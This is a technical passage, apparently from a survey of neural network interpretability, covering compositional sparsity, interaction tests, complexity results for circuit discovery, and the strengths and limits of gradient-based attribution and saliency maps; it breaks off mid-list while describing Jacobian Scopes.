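The small parts also need not mean anything. In another proof, Poggio breaks up a single unit that reads $r$ inputs and outputs 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold. One block of gates computes the sum in binary, and another compares it with the threshold. Each gate reads about two bits, and the number of gates is roughly proportional to $r \log r$. Most of the gates handle single binary digits of partial sums, and a complete account of those digits would not explain why a network classified a picture as a dog.

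Nor does a trained dense network have to follow any particular sparse composition of the function it computes. Let $s$ be the number of ones among eight bits, and let $[s \ge k]$ be 1 if $s$ is at least $k$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$[s\ge1]-[s\ge2]+[s\ge3]-\cdots-[s\ge8]$$

is 1 if $s$ is odd and 0 if it is even. A network with eight hidden units can compute this, with each unit reading all eight bits. It gives the same answers as the tree of XOR gates, but no unit in it computes the XOR of two inputs. (It does have a short explanation of its own: each unit checks whether the count has reached a certain number.)

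Compositional sparsity helps more clearly when a network's wiring matches the composition. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of $d$ inputs to within $\varepsilon$, a network with one hidden layer can need about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ parameters, while a deep network wired like the composition needs about $d\varepsilon^{-2}$. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is ten billion parameters versus a thousand, ignoring constant factors. A deep dense network can match the sparse one if its surplus weights are zero, but the theorem doesn't show that training will make them zero.

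Danhofer and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also note that one function can have many sparse compositions, and that nobody knows what determines which one a network learns. In the worst case, learning any of them is infeasible, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. But many restricted classes of functions are learnable, and practical problems may belong to them.

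*Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* also describes compositional sparsity informally as having "few" constituent functions. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) questions whether it is realistic to assume this of the quantities people want to predict. The theorem doesn't resolve that doubt, because a polynomial number of parts can still be very large.

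### Interaction prevents a split into sums

Interaction between inputs, rather than their number, prevents decomposition into parts that add up. Inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another.

Divide the inputs into two groups, $A$ and $B$, and suppose that $f$ has continuous second derivatives on a box. Then $f$ splits into a sum $g(x_A) + h(x_B)$ on that box exactly when

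$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } A \text{ and } j \text{ in } B.$$

If $f = g(x_A) + h(x_B)$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to an input in $A$ involves only $g$, so it doesn't change when an input in $B$ changes.

For the other direction, suppose that all these mixed derivatives are zero, and choose a fixed point $(a, b)$ in the box.

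1. For each $i$ in $A$, the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ doesn't change as $x_B$ moves in a straight line to $b$. So $f(x_A, x_B)$ and $f(x_A, b)$ have the same derivatives with respect to the inputs in $A$.
2. Their difference, $f(x_A, x_B) - f(x_A, b)$, therefore doesn't depend on $x_A$. Replacing $x_A$ with $a$ leaves it unchanged, so it equals $f(a, x_B) - f(a, b)$.
3. Rearranging gives

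$$f(x_A, x_B) = \underbrace{f(x_A, b)}_{g(x_A)} + \underbrace{f(a, x_B) - f(a, b)}_{h(x_B)}.$$

The regression passes this test for every division of its inputs. The product $x_1x_2$ fails it, because its mixed derivative is 1.

ReLU networks need a version without derivatives. In the toy network, the mixed derivative is zero everywhere except at the switches, where it doesn't exist, but the network is not a sum of two one-input functions. A test that works for any function changes each group from one value to another and compares the four results:

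$$D = f(x_A, x_B) - f(x_A', x_B) - f(x_A, x_B') + f(x_A', x_B').$$

$D$ is zero for all choices of values exactly when $f$ is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ each taking the values 1 and 2, the toy network gives $D = 8 - 3 - 6 + 4 = 3$, so its inputs interact.

*Learning and Testing Variable Partitions* (Bogdanov and Wang, 2020) shows that $D$ also measures how badly a split fails. When the inputs are independent, the root-mean-square error of the best sum is exactly half the root-mean-square of $D$. For the AND of two random bits, the root-mean-square of $D$ is $1/2$ and the error is $1/4$.

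A good split also requires the right groups. For example, let $f = x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + \cdots + x_ny_n$. If one group holds all the $x$s and the other all the $y$s, the groups interact heavily, because the effect of each $y_i$ depends on $x_i$. Grouping each $x_i$ with its own $y_i$ instead gives $n$ pairs that don't interact. Bogdanov and Wang find groups by estimating $D$ for every pair of inputs and separating the pairs with small values. The resulting error is at most about $kn^2$ times the smallest possible, where $k$ is the number of groups. For two groups and root-mean-square error, another algorithm gets close to the best split in time that grows as $n^5$. Bogdanov and Wang applied that algorithm to simulated robot control, where it improved on earlier ways of dividing the control variables.

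When inputs interact, a function can't be split into separate parts that add together, but it may still split into parts that combine in another way. Suppose old age doubles a patient's risk, high blood pressure triples it, and both together multiply it by six. Starting from a risk of 1, $D = 6 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 2$, so the two factors interact. If we use the logarithms of the risks instead, $D$ is zero. PREDICT similarly adds its contributions on a logarithmic scale and then converts the total into a risk.

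PARITY is a more extreme case, because no change of scale removes its interaction. For two bits, $D$ has a size of 2, the largest possible for a function with outputs of 0 and 1. But however many bits PARITY has, each half of them affects the answer only through its own parity, which is a single bit. A function whose inputs interact strongly can therefore still have a simple decomposition, if each part passes only a little information to the others.

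### Sparse interactions on masked inputs

One group of researchers argues that trained networks have few important interactions in the first place. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, study what happens to a network's output when some parts of one input, such as words in a sentence, are masked by replacing them with neutral values. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the words in the set $T$ remain. The interaction of a set $S$ is

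$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\bigl[v(T) - v(\emptyset)\bigr].$$

For two words this is the four-term difference $D$. For a larger set, it is the part of the effect that no smaller set accounts for. Adding up the interactions of all the sets within $T$, plus the output when everything is masked, always gives $v(T)$ exactly. That alone simplifies nothing, because $n$ words have $2^n$ sets. Ren and colleagues prove that only a small share of the interactions can be large if three conditions hold:

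1. Sets of more than $M$ words have no interaction, for some $M$ smaller than $n$.
2. On average, the network becomes more confident as more words remain.
3. Its confidence doesn't collapse under masking. With a fraction $q$ of the words left, the average confidence is at least $q^p$ times as high as before, for some constant $p$.

Under these conditions, the number of large interactions among sets of a given size grows roughly as $n^p$. The bound also depends on the threshold for "large", and it becomes weak if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel. In tests on three language models, $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5. With $n = 100$ words, there are about 75 million sets of five, while $n^{1.5}$ is 1,000.

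The tests used 1,000 sentences, with ten words chosen from each, giving 1,024 possible sets of words per sentence. On average, between 29 and 51 interactions were at least 5% as strong as the strongest one, depending on the model. The proved bounds averaged between 184 and 293. The condition on rising confidence failed for 10–15% of the sentences. Those sentences had more large interactions, but still only 43 to 80 on average.

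Few interactions and small parts are different things, as three functions of ten bits show. Take the input with ten ones, and mask a bit by setting it to 0:

| Function | Two-input gates needed | Nonzero interactions |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 9 | 1 |
| OR | 9 | 1,023 |
| PARITY | 9 | 1,023 |

AND has a single interaction, because its output stays zero until all ten bits are present. OR is AND with the zeros and ones swapped, yet every possible interaction is nonzero. Starting from ten zeros and masking with ones would reverse the two results. The number of interactions therefore depends on the input and mask as well as the function. It also depends on the extraction method. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), from the same research group, reports a revised method that finds sparser interactions than the original definition.

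Ren and colleagues list OR and PARITY among the exceptions to their result, along with periodic functions and outputs that contain random noise. They consider such cases unusual in practice. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) relies on the same three conditions. Even where the conditions hold, the result describes only one input and its masked versions. Ren and colleagues stress that their proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so it applies widely but can't identify parts inside the network. Thirty to fifty interactions among ten words is also a long explanation of one output.

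### The case against dense networks

Merry and colleagues argue that dense networks resist decomposition. Their example has 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and 1 output, which makes $4 \times 16 + 16 \times 16 + 16 \times 1 = 336$ connections. Explaining it piece by piece requires finding sets of connections that do something meaningful on their own, and there are $2^{336}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{101}$, possible sets. In a sparse network, missing connections suggest where one part ends and another begins, but a dense network has no such gaps. They conclude that even if meaningful parts exist, finding them is intractable.

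A large search space doesn't mean that a search is hard. A list of 71 names has about $8.5 \times 10^{101}$ possible orders, but a computer can sort it almost instantly without checking most of them. The number of possible sets of edges also doesn't distinguish dense networks from models that Merry and colleagues consider easy to divide. A linear regression with 336 inputs has 336 edges too, and therefore just as many sets of edges, but we can split it into its terms immediately.

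Without the count, the argument rests on the wiring giving no hint of where the parts are. This makes the parts harder to find, but the weights, the activity of the units and the effects of switching units off may all show where they are. Even a fully connected network can consist of two nearly separate halves if the weights between them are tiny.

Merry and colleagues' conclusion that dense networks "are not inherently explainable" also doesn't follow from their test. They present the test, a complete set of explanations for the parts and their combinations, as a sufficient condition for explainability and "explicitly *not a necessary condition*", so a model that fails it might still be explainable. The difficulty of finding an explanation doesn't show that a model is unexplainable either, because their definition depends on whether an explanation exists.

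### What is provably hard

Complexity theory provides proofs that some searches are hard. It classifies problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with their size. Problems that can be solved in polynomial time count as tractable, and the yes-or-no problems among them form the class P. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has one. A problem in a class is complete for that class if it is at least as hard as every other problem in it. On the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder still, and #P-complete problems, which ask for a count of solutions, are probably the hardest of all these.

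Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of classifier with bits as inputs. They looked at decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; perceptrons, which check whether one weighted sum reaches a threshold; and fully connected ReLU networks. Each question concerns a single answer:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
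|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs change the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ inputs? | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

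The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, which is the large regression with a threshold. An algorithm can calculate how far each input could push the sum towards the other answer, then fix the inputs with the largest effects, one at a time, until the rest can't reverse the answer even together. This takes little more computation than sorting the inputs by effect. In a ReLU network, the effect of each input depends on the others, so there is no such ranking.

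The results broadly support the common view that neural networks are harder to explain than simple models, but some questions are hard for simple models too. Counting is as hard for perceptrons as for neural networks, and finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for decision diagrams. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask instead for a set of inputs that is sufficient for every answer the model gives. This requirement makes an easy problem coNP-complete for linear models, but it makes the problem easier for neural networks and decision trees. Bassan (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, finds that even models that are sums of separate functions can be hard to explain, depending on the kind of input, the functions and the question.

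These questions are all about inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study parts of the network itself, so their results are more relevant to structure-local explanation. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the others are switched off. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for one input and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete if the circuit has to work for every input. The difficulty remains in shallow networks, and approximating the smallest size is hard in all five senses they considered. They also prove that it is hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set that changes it when the neurons are given the values they have on another input.

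Some less ambitious questions are tractable:

- **A circuit with one known essential neuron.** Switch neurons off one after another until the output changes. The neurons that were still on just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last one switched off is essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may include many neurons that it doesn't need.
- **Neurons that respond to a concept.** To find neurons that are active for every picture of a dog in a collection and inactive for every other picture, check each neuron in turn.
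- **Robustness to losing a few neurons.** To check whether one output survives the loss of any combination of ten chosen neurons, try all 1,024 combinations.

Adolfi and colleagues think the first of these explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A method by Conmy and colleagues tests components one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect on the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding circuits with at least one essential neuron. Such circuits can look convincing on the inputs researchers tested but still contain superfluous parts or fail on other inputs.

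These proofs are much stronger evidence than a count of edge sets, but they don't show that dense networks have no explanation. They concern the worst case among all fully connected networks, including those with most of their weights set to zero, so they don't show that density causes the difficulty. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Even when a small circuit for one input is hard to find, a proposed one is easy to check, because a single run shows whether it reproduces the output.

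A continuous range of inputs is harder to check, because no finite number of runs can cover it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a verification program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. The method joins the network and a proposed circuit into one larger network and proves that their outputs stay close throughout the range. The method found circuits with such guarantees in standard image networks from verification research. Its search algorithms differ in how small they can prove a circuit to be, and stronger guarantees take more computing time.

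## What gradient attributions can and cannot show

Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a network's answer can take impractically long, but computing the whole gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Many attribution methods therefore start from the gradient to score the inputs. For images, they usually show the scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map. The scores are reliable for some questions about a network but not for others, including several that people often use them to answer.

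### Four methods and a saturated unit

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the applicant's savings as a multiple of the loan and $x_2$ is the number of years at the current address. The score rises with savings until they equal the loan, and further savings add nothing. An applicant with savings of twice the loan and one year at the address scores 1.1. Without the savings, the same applicant would score 0.1.

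Savings clearly matter here, but their partial derivative is zero, because the ReLU unit is off when $x_1$ is above 1. Researchers call this saturation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give formulas for four common methods, which score this applicant as follows:

| Method | Score for input $i$ | Savings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$ | 0 | 0.1 |
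| Gradient times input | $x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | $\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x+\epsilon_k)$ | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))\,d\alpha$ | 1 | 0.1 |

The $\epsilon_k$ are random noise, here with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar x$ is a baseline that stands for the absence of the inputs, here $(0,0)$.

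The plain gradient is accurate for small changes. If the applicant spends a little of the savings, the score stays the same. The gradient does not show how the score would respond to a large change, such as losing all of the savings.

Gradient times input is exact for a weighted sum, because the terms $w_ix_i$ add up to the output. It doesn't help with this applicant, because multiplying a gradient of zero by 2 still gives zero. Its scores also depend on which input value is encoded as zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, although one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from $-1$ to 0. Their plain gradients agree, but gradient times input gives them different heatmaps. If a white pixel has a weight of 5, for example, its score is 5 under the first encoding and 0 under the second.

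SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. About 16% of the copies have savings below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average is 0.16. With half as much noise, it would be about 0.02. SmoothGrad gives the exact slope of a blurred version of the function, in which each output is an average over nearby inputs. However, the bank doesn't use the blurred version to decide.

Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For savings, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, and multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1. The scores for the two inputs sum to 1.1, exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. This property, completeness, follows from the chain rule:

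$$f(x)-f(\bar x)=\int_0^1\frac{d}{d\alpha}f(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))\,d\alpha=\sum_i(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))\,d\alpha.$$

*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes a further condition that Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised Integrated Gradients, wanted attributions to meet. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a nonzero score. For the applicant's savings, the plain gradient violates this condition and Integrated Gradients satisfies it. But the Integrated Gradients score depends on the baseline. If the bank compares the applicant with a typical customer whose savings are 1.5 times the loan, savings get a score of 0, because the extra money made no difference to the outcome.

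### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap draws attention to the largest scores, so it hides a lot when the gradient is spread out. For Gaussian entries, like those of a random network, the share of the total absolute gradient held by those larger than $z$ standard deviations is

$$\frac{\int_z^\infty t\,e^{-t^2/2}\,dt}{\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-t^2/2}\,dt}=e^{-z^2/2}.$$

The largest tenth of the entries, those above about 1.645 standard deviations, hold about 26% of the total. For a picture of 50,176 pixels, a heatmap of the top 5,018 would leave out the other 74%. To cover half of the total, 24% of the pixels are needed, and to cover 90%, 65% are needed.

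These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and a trained network's gradient may be much more concentrated. But a heatmap that colours the top tenth of pixels covers the same area whether those pixels hold 26% of the gradient or 99%, so readers need the share printed beside it to tell the two cases apart.

A heatmap also doesn't show which property of a highlighted region matters. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, gives the example of a highlight on the T wave, one of the bumps in the trace of a heartbeat. The network might be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing. When the researchers retrained their networks from different random starting weights, all the networks performed well, but their attribution maps for the same recordings had a correlation of only about 0.52. Each map may have been accurate for its own network, since the networks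 had learned different functions. But a cardiologist using the maps to learn about hearts might have drawn different conclusions depending on which network produced them.

Even a correct score can mislead someone who wants to know about the world. Suppose one sensor, $x_1$, records a patient's pulse plus electrical interference, and a second, $x_2$, records only the interference. The best estimate of the pulse is $x_1 - x_2$, with gradient $(1,-1)$. The two inputs get scores of equal magnitude, although the second alone contains no information about the pulse. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods that give suppressors nonzero scores, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The scores correctly show that the model uses the second sensor, but they don't show that the interference is related to the pulse.

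### Adding the same function to every logit

A classifier usually computes a number for each class, its logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with softmax, the same formula that attention uses. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out a problem with heatmaps made from a single logit. If we add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the probabilities don't change, because a common factor cancels:

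$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

But the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be any function with a gradient.

For example, let the logit for "dog" be $3x_1$ and the logit for "cat" be $x_1$. The probabilities depend only on $x_1$, and the gradient of the dog logit is $(3,0)$. Adding $-3x_1+10x_2$ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the gradient of the dog logit becomes $(0,10)$. A heatmap of that gradient would highlight only $x_2$, which has no effect on the probabilities.

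*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with VGG19, an image classifier. An altered version of the network gives the same final outputs as the original, and heatmaps from its probabilities are unchanged, but heatmaps from its logits tend to highlight the upper left corner of the picture whatever the class. An analyst can therefore avoid the problem by using probabilities or the difference between two logits. In the example, that difference is $2x_1$ with or without the added function.

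This shift also leaves the gradient of the training loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. But Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when a network is very confident and correct, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so small disturbances can dominate the heatmap. They also note that two networks with almost the same loss can have very different gradients, because adding a rapid, shallow sine wave changes the gradient a lot but hardly changes the loss.

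Logit gradients often look sensible in ordinary networks, which is puzzling if they can be almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of the pictures in each class. If so, $e^{f_i(x)}$ is proportional to how likely the picture $x$ is among pictures of class $i$, and the logit's gradient is the direction that makes the picture more typical of class $i$.

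To test the idea, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One had ordinary training, one had extra training to improve this hidden model of pictures, one had extra training to make it worse, and one had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated pictures by following each network's logit gradients, and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class. It recognised the class in 59% of the pictures from the ordinary network, 73% from the improved one, 16% from the worsened one and 80% from the one with the penalty.

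The networks whose gradients produced more recognisable pictures also gave better heatmaps. When Srinivas and Fleuret blanked out the pixels with the lowest scores, accuracy held up best for the improved network and the one with the penalty. Gradients from those two networks even identified unimportant pixels for the ordinary network better than its own gradients did. A heatmap can therefore pass this kind of test by capturing what pictures look like, even if it doesn't capture how the network under study decides. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for explanation but, where there is no alternative, recommend networks trained in one of these two ways. In their experiment, such training lowered accuracy from 78% to 72% for the improved network and to 77% for the one with the penalty.

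### A limit on complete and linear methods

Completeness does not guarantee accuracy. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that complete methods can be useless for questions about how a model behaves near an input. Their theorem covers complete methods that are also linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of revealing an input over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

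The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The question is about the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, such as whether slightly raising one feature raises the output.
2. The baseline, or some of the baselines if the method averages over several, lies outside that neighbourhood.
3. The possible models include functions made of enough straight pieces. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

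If an analyst answers a yes-or-no question about a model using only the scores, then by the theorem the sum of two rates is at most 1: the lowest rate of correct answers over all models for which "yes" is right, and the lowest rate over all models for which "no" is right. A coin toss also achieves a sum of 1.

The proof constructs two models with the same scores and opposite behaviour near the input. With one input, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, two such models are

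$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness both scores are 1. But near the input $f$ has a slope of 1 and $g$ has a slope of $-1$, because $g$ rises to 1.5 at the halfway point before falling to 1. No rule that uses only the score can distinguish them. With more inputs, the same ambiguity can arise for any one of them. If two models are sums of one-input functions and differ only in the function for that input, linearity keeps all the other scores the same.

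The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that these methods fail on typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on trained networks, with tasks such as finding a change that would alter a decision and detecting whether a network relies on a spurious feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It gives the correct slope for both $f$ and $g$, and it is reliable as long as the slope changes little within the neighbourhood of interest. The example of the bank's applicant shows what happens when the slope changes more.

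Bilodeau and colleagues also show that running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can answer a precisely stated question, often better than an attribution method can. Suppose the question is whether any change within an applicant's reach would reverse a refusal, and 5% of those changes would. The chance that 90 randomly chosen changes all fail is $0.95^{90}$, or about 1%. The number of runs needed grows as successful changes become rarer. If only one in a million works, the same assurance requires about 4.6 million runs.

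### Recourse conflicts with robustness

A person who gets an unwelcome decision may want recourse, a feasible change that would reverse it. People also expect explanations to be robust, so that nearly identical cases get nearly identical attribution scores. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no attribution method can always provide both.

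A small example shows why. Suppose a charity funds small projects that cost at most £10,000 and large ones that cost at least £30,000, and applicants can change their budgets by up to £15,000. An applicant asking for £12,000 can reach only the lower limit, so a useful score for the budget must be negative, meaning "ask for less". An applicant asking for £28,000 can reach only the upper limit and needs a positive score. Everyone in between can reach at least one limit, so they need a nonzero score too. But a score that changes smoothly from negative to positive has to pass through zero, and the applicant at that point gets no advice. A method can avoid this only by jumping from "less" to "more" between two almost identical budgets.

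Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for several popular methods, including SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Their proof also covers counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed input that would get a different decision. One way to avoid the conflict is to let a method return several attributions. The applicant asking for £20,000 could then learn that either cutting or raising the request by £10,000 would work. For some classes of functions, the conflict doesn't arise. For example, if the charity had only an upper limit, "ask for less" would be right for everyone above it.

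### Sanity checks with random weights

Early users often judged heatmaps by eye. If the network answered "bird" and the heatmap outlined the bird, the explanation looked right. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned.

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working backwards. The second trains a new network on the same pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Neither resulting network encodes the real relationship between pictures and labels, so a heatmap that reflects this relationship should change a great deal.

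Plain gradients changed when the weights were randomized, and so did the heatmaps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradient entries at each ReLU, gave nearly the same heatmap even when all the weights were random. Its output closely resembled that of an edge detector, a simple untrained filter that outlines the shapes in a picture.

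Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights from the top layers down. The bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because multiplying by the pixel values reproduces the image in the heatmap. Rankings of the pixels by the absolute value of their scores also stayed similar. When the rankings kept the signs, however, the similarity fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

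An earlier paper by members of the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that this result came partly from ignoring the signs of the attributions. The later paper addressed their concerns by measuring similarity both with and without the signs.

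Two papers from 2021 added to the disagreement. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights, and that the results depend on how those weights are drawn. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* showed that the outcome also depends on the data. Its experiment used pictures built to contain two objects and networks trained to identify only one of them. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object and passed this version of the test. On that evidence, the sanity check gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

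Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that heatmaps from HiT, an image classifier, changed substantially when the model was given random weights, and takes this as a sign that the original heatmaps show what the model uses. The result doesn't establish that, because a heatmap of pure noise would also pass if the noise were computed from the weights. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum requirement, although failing it is good evidence that a heatmap doesn't explain what a network learned.

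### Gradients that highlight the wrong block

The plain gradient passed the sanity checks, but in 2021 it did badly on a test with a known right answer. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture has two blocks, stacked vertically in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the correct label, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information.

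Networks trained on these pictures were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the uninformative block almost never changed their answers. But their gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues also made a dataset with the digit always on top, and there the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that a gradient can "leak" features from other pictures, highlighting places where the digit could have been as well as where it is.

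The function $f=x_1+x_2$ shows how this can happen, where each input measures the evidence for a 1 in one of the blocks. For a picture with a 1 in the upper block and no evidence in the lower one, the input is $(1,0)$ and the gradient is $(1,1)$. The gradient is correct, since evidence in the lower block would raise the output as much as evidence in the upper block, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the lower block contributed to this answer. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Its gradient is equally large in every block where the signal can appear, and zero in blocks that never contain it.

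They also tested ordinary pictures. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients in each picture, or only those with the smallest, and trained new networks on what was left. If large gradients mark useful pixels, networks trained on the large-gradient pixels should be more accurate. This was true of fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers. But for standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy whenever the researchers kept less than 40% of the picture.

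Robust training repeatedly searches for small changes to a picture that would mislead the network, and trains the network to resist them. Networks trained this way gave a different result, however. On BlockMNIST, their gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the other block. On the ordinary pictures, the pixels with the largest gradients were consistently more useful than those with the smallest. Shah and colleagues left open why robust training helps. A year earlier, Srinivas and Fleuret had noted that robust training resembles their extra training, because both often work by limiting how sharply the output can change around each picture.

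### Smoother heatmaps and smoother networks

Heatmaps of plain gradients from ReLU networks tend to look grainy. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that much of this grain reflects sharp changes in slope where ReLU units switch on and off, rather than noise. Smoothing the heatmap therefore removes real information about the network.

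They measure graininess by expected frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones to very fine ones, and the expected frequency is the average fineness of the waves in the heatmap, weighted by their strength. As a stand-in for lost faithfulness, they use the difference between a method's expected frequency and that of the plain gradient. They applied both measures to two convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. One used ReLU, and the other used a smooth curve in its place:

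| Method | ReLU: graininess | ReLU: gap | Smooth curve: graininess | Smooth curve: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

In the ReLU network, SmoothGrad reduces graininess by about a quarter and opens a large gap. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function before training reduces graininess by almost half, and the plain gradient of that network needs little further smoothing. In a large vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, SmoothGrad lowered graininess only from 0.222 to 0.221.

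The gap is a narrow measure of faithfulness. It is zero for the plain gradient by definition, which doesn't make the gradient a good explanation, and two quite different heatmaps can have the same expected frequency. But the result gives developers who want clearer gradients a reason to train networks that have them, which also fits the findings on robust training. An auditor who smooths the heatmap of a finished network is partly describing a different function.

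### Jacobian Scopes for language models

For a language model, the natural unit of attribution is the token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score each token in a prompt by its effect on the final hidden state $y$, the vector from which the model computes its logits for the next token. Let $J_t$ be the Jacobian of $y$ with respect to the vector of token $t$. The influence of that token is

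$$\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert,$$

where $v$ is a chosen direction. This is the furthest that $y$ can move along $v$, per unit of change, when the token's vector changes slightly. One backward pass gives the scores for all the tokens. Liu and colleagues use three directions:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the direction that raises the logit of one particular next word.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small step changes the whole set of next-word probabilities the most.
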